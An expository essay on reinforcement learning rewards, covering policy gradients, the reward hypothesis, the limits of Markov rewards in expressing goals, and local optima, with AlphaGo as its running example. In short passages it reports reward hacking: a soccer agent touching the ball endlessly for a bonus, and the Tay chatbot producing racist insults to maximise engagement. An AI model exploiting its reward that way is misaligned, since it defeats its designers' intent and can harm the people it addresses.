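# Whether clearly specified reward objectives limit what reinforcement learning systems can learn

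## What a reward objective is and four ways it might limit learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. The system gradually does more of whatever led to reward, without being shown the right action. Researchers have trained programs this way to play board games and video games, move robot arms, and, more recently, solve problems in mathematics and programming. Some researchers think a well-defined reward, such as winning a game, limits what a system can discover, while others think a simple reward is enough for learning almost anything if the environment is rich.

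In December 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi from only their rules and beat the strongest programs at each. Two months later, Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) examined how well such methods would work outside games. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told the magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing." Almost every game has a "simply enunciated goal", and AlphaZero's was expressed as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give the right weight to human life in situations nobody foresaw, and someone has to express all of that as a number.

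The article also raises concerns separate from the one about goals. Chess and Go players see the whole board, while doctors and negotiators work with hidden information. A computer can simulate a board game perfectly, but not bad weather or a bottle cap. So if methods like AlphaZero's do badly outside games, the simple goal may not be the reason.

Taken literally, the remark about goals is about how hard they are to specify, and recent work mostly limits itself to that problem. *Habitats* (2026), which proposes evolving reward functions together with the policies they train, accepts that a well-specified reward can produce complex and highly capable behaviour, but argues that specifying the reward is the bottleneck in open-ended domains. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says reinforcement learning has advanced where a reference answer or an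 executable test settles whether the output is right, and has had more difficulty where success is ambiguous and has several dimensions. Neither paper makes the stronger claim that a clear reward limits what a system can learn, and judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### The loop, with Go as the example

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard set-up as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the exchange repeats. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Learning means changing the network's weights to increase later rewards.

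In Go, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the environment consists of the rules and the opponent. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 150 moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, partly by reinforcement learning. The reward was zero on every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

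The sum of the rewards over an attempt is the return. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With γ = 0.99, Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. The objective is the return that a policy earns on average:

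$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

Here π is the policy and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The average is over the opponent's choices, randomness in the environment, and the policy's own sampling of moves. For a game of Go without draws or discounting, the formula reduces to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A win by half a point counts as much as a large win, and the formula doesn't include style or resemblance to human play.

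### What an update does

AlphaGo's reinforcement learning stage used a policy gradient, a family of methods that also serves for training language models. The idea, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* puts it in a tutorial, is to push up the probability of actions that lead to a higher return and push down the probability of those that lead to a lower one. In symbols, and leaving the discount aside, the weights move in the direction

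$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The first factor, the advantage $A_t$, measures how much better the chosen action $a_t$ did than the policy does on average from the situation $s_t$. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make $a_t$ more likely in $s_t$. The update therefore makes the action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse.

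In its simplest form, the update multiplies by only the result of the game. Every move the program made becomes slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss, whether or not the move itself was good. This works because good moves occur more often in won games than in lost ones, so the mistaken updates cancel out over many games. Subtracting the expected result, as the advantage does, reduces the noise.

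A hypothetical position shows how this affects a rare good move. Suppose the policy chooses among three moves, playing A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and that it wins 50% of games after A, 60% after B and 95% after C. On the scale from −1 to +1, the moves are worth 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and the policy's average is 0.087. The update makes B more likely because its value is above that average, and A less likely because its value is below it. With the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities, the average push on each move is its advantage times how often the policy plays it. C is by far the best move, but because the policy rarely plays it, the push on C is less than a fifth of the push on B.

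That is the push averaged over endless play. In any particular hundred games from this position there is a 37% chance that the policy never plays C at all, and then no result of C's enters the sum. An action never tried is never reinforced. (Its probability may still drift, because probabilities have to add up to one and because a network shares its weights between similar positions, but no evidence about the move itself lies behind the drift.)

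### Where the experience comes from

A learner therefore depends heavily on which actions it tries. Exploration means trying actions that the current policy does not rate best, to learn what they lead to. The simplest method takes a random action a small, fixed fraction of the time. A more targeted method adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has rarely taken. A plain policy-gradient method explores only by sampling from its own policy, which, according to OpenAI's tutorial, typically becomes less random during training.

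This can leave the system at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy scores higher. For example, a Go program might have built its whole game around one opening, so that any slight departure loses, even though another opening with different follow-up play would win more. Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that they find the best policy overall.

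A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. Go's reward is sparse because all the moves in a game share a single score, but every game produces a score, and one of the two players always wins. Learning is harder when nearly every attempt at a task scores zero, because a beginner has no higher-scoring attempts to compare with the rest, and so no basis for an update.

In self-play, a system trains against current or past copies of itself. The practice goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. It is useful because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so a change in strategy tends to show up in the results. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because a policy trained only against its latest version can overfit to that opponent.

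Human data are records of human behaviour that designers use to start, steer or constrain training. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server, and it predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning then started from those weights and produced a network that beat the original in more than 80% of games. But the original network worked better in AlphaGo's search procedure. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans pick a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

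### What "clearly specified" leaves open

An objective is clearly specified when a computer can determine, without anyone's judgement, whether the system has achieved it. Such an objective can still be the wrong one, give the learner no feedback on its progress, or never be achieved, though people tend to assume that a clear specification rules out these problems.

A clearly specified reward can be the wrong one. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball. Contact is easy to compute, but the agent might learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again indefinitely instead of trying to win.

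A reward objective can also be correct but give almost no guidance from step to step. Murphy gives the example of a column of five cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom cell. Without discounting, moving up from the middle cell is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can still reach the goal eventually either way. The agent therefore has no reason to head towards the goal now. A discount factor of 0.9 fixes this by making the shorter route worth more.

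A reward can also be clear and correct while the behaviour it rewards stays out of reach for decades. The goal of beating the world's best Go players was easy to state. Yet Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo, and that experts expected to wait at least another ten years. The methods changed over that time while the goal stayed the same.

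### The limiting argument

The idea that a clear objective must limit what a system can learn is older than any of these systems. Plaat was taught as a student that computers, being deterministic, could never do something new, and then worked on game programs whose moves seemed new and at times creative. Present-day research usually presents the idea with a diagnosis of earlier systems' limits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes earlier successes as confined to structured environments with fixed rules and objectives, and learning that stagnates at a "learning wall".

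1. A system can at best do what its reward ranks highest.
2. A clearly specified reward names something narrow.
3. Training only follows improvements in that reward.
4. Therefore what the designer wrote down bounds what the system can discover.

It sounds like a single argument, but the premises point at three different obstacles, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since the best policy under $J$ is whichever one $J$ ranks first. This is a problem only if no reward function of the allowed kind ranks behaviours as the goal does, which is an expressive limit. Most of the literature allows only rewards that depend on the current state and action, or on the latest step. Murphy's counterexample is an agent in the video game Minecraft that is instructed to shear a sheep, where a single frame may not show whether the agent has done it. Researchers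 dealt with this by scoring a stretch of recent frames, which allows a wider class of rewards. According to the reward hypothesis, some such class is wide enough for every goal.

The word "narrow" in premise 2 can mean that the reward is short to write down, or that achieving it takes only a few abilities. The first is true of Go, but the second does not follow from it. With about 250 moves available at each of about 150 turns, there are roughly $10^{360}$ possible games. AlphaGo's designers wrote a rule that labels finished games as won or lost, but they did not specify which moves win. The premise requires a breadth limit, meaning that maximising the reward in the given environment takes only a narrow set of abilities. Go has such a limit because translating a sentence or recognising a face never earns reward in the game, so a Go program has no occasion to learn either.

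But that limit comes as much from the board as from the reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* attributes it to the finite supply of challenges and proposes an environment that keeps generating new ones. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result. For learning to be open-ended, the agent must be able to keep acquiring useful information about its environment, and its performance must depend on that information. Neither unbounded rewards nor an infinite set of actions is enough. For example, if a button gives one point per press forever, the return has no upper bound, but the agent has nothing to learn after the first press.

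Premise 3 describes the update correctly and leads to a search limit, where the best behaviour under the reward exists but training does not find it. Move C, which the policy played 1% of the time, is a mild example. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites a much stricter one. If retraining preserves support, meaning that it only redistributes probability among things the system could already produce, an autonomous system cannot discover anything valid outside that initial range. But a typical policy network gives every legal move some probability above zero, so formally no sequence of legal moves lies outside its range. In practice, what matters is whether a given sequence has a probability of one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

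The obstacles also call for different fixes. An expressive limit requires another kind of reward, because more training won't help. A search limit requires better exploration, better opponents or a better starting point, but no change to the reward. A breadth limit requires a different training environment, though the reward and the algorithm may both be fine. Versions of the argument often fail to separate these limits. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (2026), for instance, warns that systems may become ever more efficient planners within a constrained solution space without extending the range of problems they can reliably solve. That could happen because the system fails to find solutions the objective would have rewarded, or because the environment never required them.

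There is also a case that a reward objective leaves the outcome of learning open. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts reinforcement learning with imitation. An imitator minimises its distance from an existing pattern, so the desired outcome is known in advance, whereas maximising reward does not prescribe where behaviour will end up. This contrast is only suggestive, since the return in Go cannot exceed 1, however good the player. Still, a bound on the score is different from a bound on the ways of earning it, and the step from premises 1 to 3 to the conclusion conflates the two.

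People who make the argument often add a fourth claim, that a clear goal keeps behaviour within what the designers intended. This claim, usually offered as a reassurance, is about what a system does learn, whereas the expressive, search and breadth limits are about what it fails to learn. What designers write down can differ from what they intend, so the claim does not follow from the conclusion that a system can discover only what its designer wrote down. When the two differ, reward hacking can occur, in which a system earns a high reward in a way nobody wanted. Domingos's example in Quanta Magazine was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 with the objective of engaging people. Engagement is easy to measure, and by his account Tay found that racist insults were the best way to get it. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

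## Which goals a reward function can express

The first premise of the limiting argument is that a system can at best do what its reward ranks highest. This limits the system only if no reward function ranks behaviour the way the goal does. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that there is always a reward function that matches the goal. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal the agent receives.

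The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Sutton's hypothesis is only that rewards can express goals, which is weaker than the later claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

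### A single behaviour is always expressible

Suppose the designers know which policy they want, and it is deterministic, meaning it fixes one action for each state. (A state describes the situation fully enough to determine the odds of what comes next.) They can set the reward to 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. The desired policy then receives 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when γ is 0.9. A policy that deviates in any state it reaches has a lower return.

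Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, extend this to sets of policies. If designers list several permitted actions for each state and penalize any other action by 1, the optimal policies are exactly those that take only listed actions. They also prove the converse, that a set of policies no such lists describe cannot be the optimal set for any ordinary reward.

This settles the matter in Sutton's favour for single behaviours, but the result is somewhat limited because designers must already know the right behaviour to write the reward. For Go, they would have to write down the right move in every position. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour for roughly this reason, since it leaves the agent nothing to work out. A reward for winning is useful because someone can write it without knowing how to win. The harder test is therefore whether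 a goal stated in some other way can always be turned into a reward.

### Two states and two actions

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, set up that test as a story about a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. They restrict her to Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They then consider three things Alice might mean by a task:

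- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than every other policy;
- an ordering of policies, possibly partial, with some great, some good and some to avoid;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning fixed-length sequences of states and actions, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

Their main theorem is that each of the three types of task includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture in some environments. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north, south, east or west is acceptable, but no Markov reward ranks these four policies above all the others.

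The smallest case has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Alice's task is to choose differently in the two states. Write $V_{12}$ for the return of the policy that takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. She accepts the policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. Suppose for now that the actions do not affect where Bob goes next, so that he alternates between left and right whatever he does. The discounted number of visits to each state is then the same for every policy. Call these numbers $d_L$ and $d_R$. The return of any policy splits into a left part and a right part:

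$$V_{ij} = d_L\, r(L,i) + d_R\, r(R,j)$$

Adding up the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding up the two rejected ones. Therefore

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both acceptable policies beat both rejected ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right side, which is impossible.

For example, suppose each state counts once and Alice gives a reward of 1 for action 1 in the left state and 1 for action 2 in the right state. Policy 12 earns 2, and the rejected policies earn 1 each. But policy 21, which she likes just as much as 12, earns 0, the lowest total. If she also gives 1 for each of policy 21's actions, every action earns 1 and all four policies tie at 2.

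No reward can express the task even if the actions influence Bob's movements. Abel and colleagues prove that if a reward captures a set of acceptable policies, one can turn any policy in the set into the best one by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. Policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, so changing one into the other one state at a time always produces a rejected policy first.

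If Alice would be happy with either acceptable policy, she can pick 12 and reward it directly, as in the easy result. But she cannot leave the choice open. That matters when she does not know in advance which of the two Bob will find easier, or when she cares how the reward ranks the policies he passes through while learning. Skalse and Abate think the ranking is the important part, because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

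Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions, and ran an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be expressed. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell markedly as those policies became more different from one another, as expected from the one-change-at-a-time requirement. The share was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat the rest than when they had to tie for best. The experiment is good evidence that inexpressible tasks are common among all conceivable tasks. It is weak evidence about the tasks anyone would want to set, because the environments were tiny and people's goals are not random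 sets of policies.

The algorithm is efficient, at least when the rewards can take any numerical value, but it needs a full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that this description is necessary by constructing two environments in which the actions have opposite effects. They give a task that a state-based reward can capture in either environment, but that no single state-based reward can capture in both.

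### What a goal has to be like

Counterexamples show that the hypothesis fails for some goals without showing which. Bowling and colleagues answer that more general question. They describe a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions the agent goes through, and between lotteries over histories, since neither the world nor the policy need be predictable. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational preferences in the 1940s:

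- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance $p$ of A with C otherwise is at least as good as the same chance of B with C otherwise, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

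Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ ranks lotteries by its expected value. From there a reward is one step away. After each new step $t$ following a history $h$, pay the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum is the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. So every goal that satisfies the four axioms has a reward, provided the reward is allowed to depend on the entire history. Computing it can then require remembering everything that has happened, which Bowling and colleagues note an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do.

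For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories A and B multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

A common beginning may shrink a preference, but it may not reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, give that a utility of 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the single step $t$. The condition becomes

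$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

This is the familiar discounted sum written one step at a time, as the current reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The discount may vary from step to step, which is more general than the usual constant γ. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward of this form exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, and they provide a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

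Alice's task breaks the fifth axiom. She wants Bob to take action 2 on the right if he took action 1 on the left, and action 1 if he took action 2. Her preference between two continuations therefore reverses with the beginning, but multiplying the gap between them by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse its sign. Her goal is reasonable and clear, but the state is missing one bit of information, the action Bob took on the left. If the state on the right records that action, Alice can give a reward of 1 for choosing differently, and both acceptable policies are optimal.

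More memory does not help a goal that violates one of the first four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses how much these axioms exclude. Completeness rules out goals with incomparable parts, as when someone has no view on how justice trades against mercy, which is different from valuing them equally. Independence rules out the preferences in the Allais paradox, in which people switch between two gambles when only the part common to both changes. A related worry is that people often behave irrationally. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That seems right, but it does not help someone whose goal really does have incomparable parts. That person would have to settle the trade-off before writing a reward, or else accept an arbitrary trade-off in the reward.

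### Several objectives at once

Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designers could score each objective with its own reward and then combine them. Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can rank every policy the same way as the combination only if the combination is a weighted sum. A designer can therefore make a unit of safety worth ten units of punctuality, but except in degenerate cases she cannot put safety first and use punctuality only to break ties, rank policies by whichever objective they do worst on, or maximise one objective subject to a minimum on another.

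Minimum requirements are the most practical of these, and a hypothetical taxi firm shows how they can violate independence. The firm wants the highest earnings at which its average safety margin is at least zero. Plan A earns 1 with a margin of 0. Plan B earns 3 with a margin of −1, so the firm must choose A over it. Plan C earns nothing and has a margin of +1. Suppose the firm instead tosses a coin each day and follows C on tails. If it follows A on heads, it earns 0.5 on average, with an average margin of 0.5. If it follows B on heads, it earns 1.5 on average, and its average margin is exactly zero, which is allowed. The firm prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss with B to the coin toss with A, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues build a similar example to show that constrained goals can also violate continuity.

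*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the same reasoning to animals. A single reward can combine many drives, such as hunger and thirst, even if their weights vary with circumstances, because the state can include those circumstances. A problem arises only when a drive takes the form of a threshold on an average.

The difficulty arises largely because the firm's requirement concerns an average. If the firm instead required each journey to be safe, a journey's worth would depend only on its own history, and a reward with enough memory could express it. A designer can often choose between the two versions, and the per-journey version is frequently closer to what people mean by a safety rule.

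For goals that do need the first version, Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms, and they suggest a general method for any smooth combination $U$ of the separate returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$. It follows the gradient

$$\nabla U = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\, \nabla J_i$$

Each update is an ordinary policy-gradient step for a weighted sum of the rewards. But the weights change with the policy, so the designers could not have written down one combined reward at the start. They also have to estimate every return separately.

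### Risk, and keeping options open

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes its average total reward, so it will take an even chance of 11 points or nothing over a certain 5. Economists model people who prefer the certain 5 by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that this method does not work for Markov rewards. If two such rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then the return of one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's, so rewards given step by step cannot add up to the logarithm of another reward's total.

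The reason is again memory, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already won. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the designers penalise variance heavily enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the number received, so that the total is always 1. A policy without access to the first result cannot do this, but adding that result to the state solves the problem.

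The theorem is also stricter than some applications require, since it covers every conceivable trajectory in every environment. Skalse and Abate concede that when an environment branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, a second reward can transform the total in any way the designers like. But they object that the designers would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write this reward, and that it would not work in other environments.

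They make the same objection about tasks they call modal, which depend on what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need never go back, but it must not cross a one-way door. In any particular environment, an ordinary reward can express this, for instance by penalising every state with no way back. But no single reward can express a modal task in all environments, unless the modal part of the instruction makes no difference, because different environments have different one-way doors. Someone would have to list the bad states by hand, and then the agent would no longer be learning about an unknown world.

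Skalse and Abate propose that the agent learn the missing fact. Alongside its main task, it would estimate how well it could do at the side task of returning to the start, and its reward would depend on that estimate. They sketch this method without testing it, and say a likely problem is that an agent that mostly practises its main task may explore too little to learn whether it could get back.

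### Visiting everywhere equally

Some goals are about how an agent spreads its time. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study a family of these, which includes imitating a demonstrator's pattern of visits and exploring an environment evenly. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy π spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The ordinary objective is a weighted sum of these shares, with the rewards as the weights:

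$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a)$$

If the goal is even coverage, the agent must instead maximise the entropy, $-\sum d_\pi \log d_\pi$, which is largest when all the shares are equal. Entropy is a curved function of the shares, so no fixed set of weights reproduces it.

A hub with one room on either side shows why. From the hub, the agent enters the left or right room and then returns. If one room gives more reward, the best policy is always to go there. If both give the same reward, always going left is as good as dividing the visits equally. No fixed reward therefore makes the even division strictly best. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but that some of these goals have none. Skalse and Abate give a similar example from rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play each option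 a third of the time.

The even-coverage goal is clearly specified, since a computer can count the visits and calculate the entropy, but an ordinary reward cannot express it. A Markov reward can easily express many badly chosen goals, for example by giving a bonus for touching the ball in soccer. The theorems in this area are about whether a reward can express a goal, which is a separate question from whether the goal is clearly specified.

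Zahavy and colleagues overcome the restriction by changing the reward during training. In each round, an adversary sets new rewards based on where the agent has been. When the goal is even coverage, it assigns higher rewards to neglected places. The agent then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with those rewards. In the example, it goes left in one round and right in the next, and the average over rounds approaches an even division. With suitable algorithms, the remaining error after $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The drawback is that the agent must solve a long series of training problems instead of one, with a reward that keeps changing.

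### The cost of a richer objective

Most of the repairs so far add memory, and reward machines do so systematically. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, with a separate reward function for each stage and events that trigger the move from one to the next. For the task "fetch the key, then open the door", touching the door gives a reward of 0 in the first stage and 1 in the second. The agent sees which stage it is in, so the reward is Markov again from its point of view.

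A reward machine has a finite number of stages, which limits what it can track. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) notes that reward machines typically cannot count without limit or compare stored quantities. The paper extends them with a language that can hold variables, which allows rules such as "after moving north by some distance, move south by the same distance". But the agent then has to learn over every combination of environment state and memory state, and the number of memory states can be infinite.

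Adding even a modest memory means the system takes much more training if it treats each combination of remembered facts separately. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the past multiply the number of states by about a million, so each one comes up far less often in training. A neural network can reduce this problem by treating similar states alike. Still, the added memory that lets the reward express the goal also makes good behaviour harder to find.

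No format seems to be both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives, among them Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic. Several of them can each express a task that the others cannot. The most expressive formats can state every objective that the less expressive ones below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. Markov rewards remain the default largely for computational reasons. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that these rewards suit dynamic programming, which a great many planning and learning algorithms rely on to work out a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

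### Winning a game and proving a theorem

None of these obstacles applies to a goal like "win". The final position in Go determines the result, so a reward that depends only on that position is Markov. It ranks policies by their chance of winning, and this preference satisfies the axioms. Go's reward does apply a threshold, since it ignores the size of a win. A Markov reward can express this because the threshold applies to each finished game and the final board shows the margin. The taxi firm's threshold, by contrast, applied to an average over many days.

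"Prove the theorem" is just as easy to express. The reward is 1 if a proof checker accepts the finished text and 0 if it rejects it. When a language model writes the proof, the state is usually all the text so far. This already includes the history of the attempt, so there is no need to add memory to the state, as there is in other tasks. Any score a program can compute from the finished text is therefore a Markov reward in this setting.

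The theorems do apply to some things people might want besides success. A mathematician may hope for a variety of proofs, and a Go player for a variety of openings. A reward for success alone gives no credit for variety, and wanting an even spread has the same form as wanting to visit both rooms equally often. Wanting a proof that readers find illuminating raises a different problem, because no one has a program that measures how illuminating a proof is.

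The reward may also differ from what a designer has in mind in how it ranks imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate wanted a reward to rank these policies correctly, because they are the ones training actually produces. A win-or-lose reward ranks them by their chance of success. A designer would surely prefer a prover that reliably gets to the last lemma over one that writes nonsense, but if neither ever finishes a proof, both score exactly 0.

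## Local optima and objectives that mislead the search

Training can miss the best policy even when the reward ranks every policy correctly. Each update compares only the actions that the current policy tries, and it values each one by what that policy does afterwards. A good first step therefore gets a low value when the current policy would not follow it with the right actions.

### A corridor of twenty steps

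In a simple example, an agent starts at one end of a corridor twenty steps long. At every point it can leave, which gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the attempt, or step forward, which subtracts 0.01. Reaching the far end adds 1. Walking the whole corridor therefore gives a total reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, eight times the reward for leaving at once. The designers want the agent to reach the far end, and doing so gives the highest total reward.

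An untrained policy that picks either action with equal probability reaches the end with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in a million attempts. Write $V_k$ for its average return when $k$ steps remain. Then

$$V_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-0.01 + V_{k-1}), \qquad V_0 = 1$$

$V_k$ settles at 0.09 far from the end. Stepping forward at the start is therefore worth about 0.08, compared with 0.1 for leaving, so the update makes leaving more likely. This is correct for the current policy, because after one step forward it will almost certainly leave a little later anyway, with the step penalties subtracted from its reward.

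Going on beats leaving only in the last six positions, and the random policy gets that far about once in 16,000 attempts. One step from the end, going on is clearly better, but the policy gets there so rarely that the average push towards going on is over ten thousand times weaker than the push towards leaving at the start. As leaving becomes more likely, the agent reaches the far end even less often. Training settles on leaving at once, which is a local optimum. Going on slightly more often only lowers the agent's average reward, and it would have to change its behaviour at all twenty positions to do better.

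The outcome depends on the starting policy. If the agent began by stepping forward 88% of the time at every position, it would reach the end in about 8% of attempts, and stepping forward at the start would already be worth slightly more than leaving. The same reward and update would then lead to 0.8.

An objective is deceptive when its score falls along the path that leads to the best solution. Consider the policies that walk a fixed number of steps and then leave. Leaving at once earns 0.1, leaving after one step earns 0.09, and leaving after nineteen earns −0.09. Only the policy that walks all twenty steps does better than the one that walks none. (StarCraft has a similar dip, since a player who is good with ground units does worse at first on switching to air units.)

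### What the convergence theorems promise

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved a result that seems to contradict the corridor example. They studied tabular softmax policies, which give every action in every state its own adjustable score and convert those scores into probabilities. If training uses the exact gradient, small enough steps and a distribution of starting states that includes every state, the policy approaches the global optimum from any initial policy.

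The condition on starting states matters a great deal. Suppose attempts in the corridor begin at random positions. From those that begin one step from the end, the policy learns to go on, because going on is worth 0.99 there. That raises the value of the position before it, so the policy learns to go on from there too, and so on back to the start. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds without this coverage. They also analysed a chain of states in which training always begins at one end and the only reward is at the other. If the policy gives the right action a probability below a quarter in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though the policy is far from optimal. The chain is flat rather than deceptive, because no smaller reward draws the agent the other way.

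Even with full coverage, the wait can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed environments with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average value within 0.07 of the best. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, η is the step size, γ is the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The learner has exact gradients, starts equally often in every state and begins with a policy that treats all actions alike. The delay compounds along a chain: each key state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places earlier. Leaving constants aside, a thousand updates for one state become about 32,000 two places on, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. These environments are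 worst cases that Li and colleagues designed to be hard, so they say little about typical problems. They do show that a proof of eventual success is compatible with never finishing.

The natural policy gradient removes this particular delay by rescaling each update so that an action no longer gets a small update just because the policy rarely picks it. In the Go example with three moves, C's 1% probability would no longer weaken the update toward that excellent move. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, this method gets within ε of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, regardless of the number of states.

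Real learners must estimate the gradient from the actions they sample, and the natural gradient's advantage can then reverse. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) examines problems with one state and positive, noise-free rewards. The sampled natural gradient raises the score of whichever action the policy tries. A mediocre action that comes up a few times early on becomes more likely, so it comes up more often, and the policy may never try the best action again. Mei and colleagues proved that the method can settle on any of the actions with some positive probability. The ordinary softmax gradient is slower but does converge to the best action in this setting. They also proved that a method that learns only from its own samples either converges to the optimum no faster than a rate proportional to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, or has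 some chance of never reaching it. The result matters in practice because PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods, grew out of the natural gradient.

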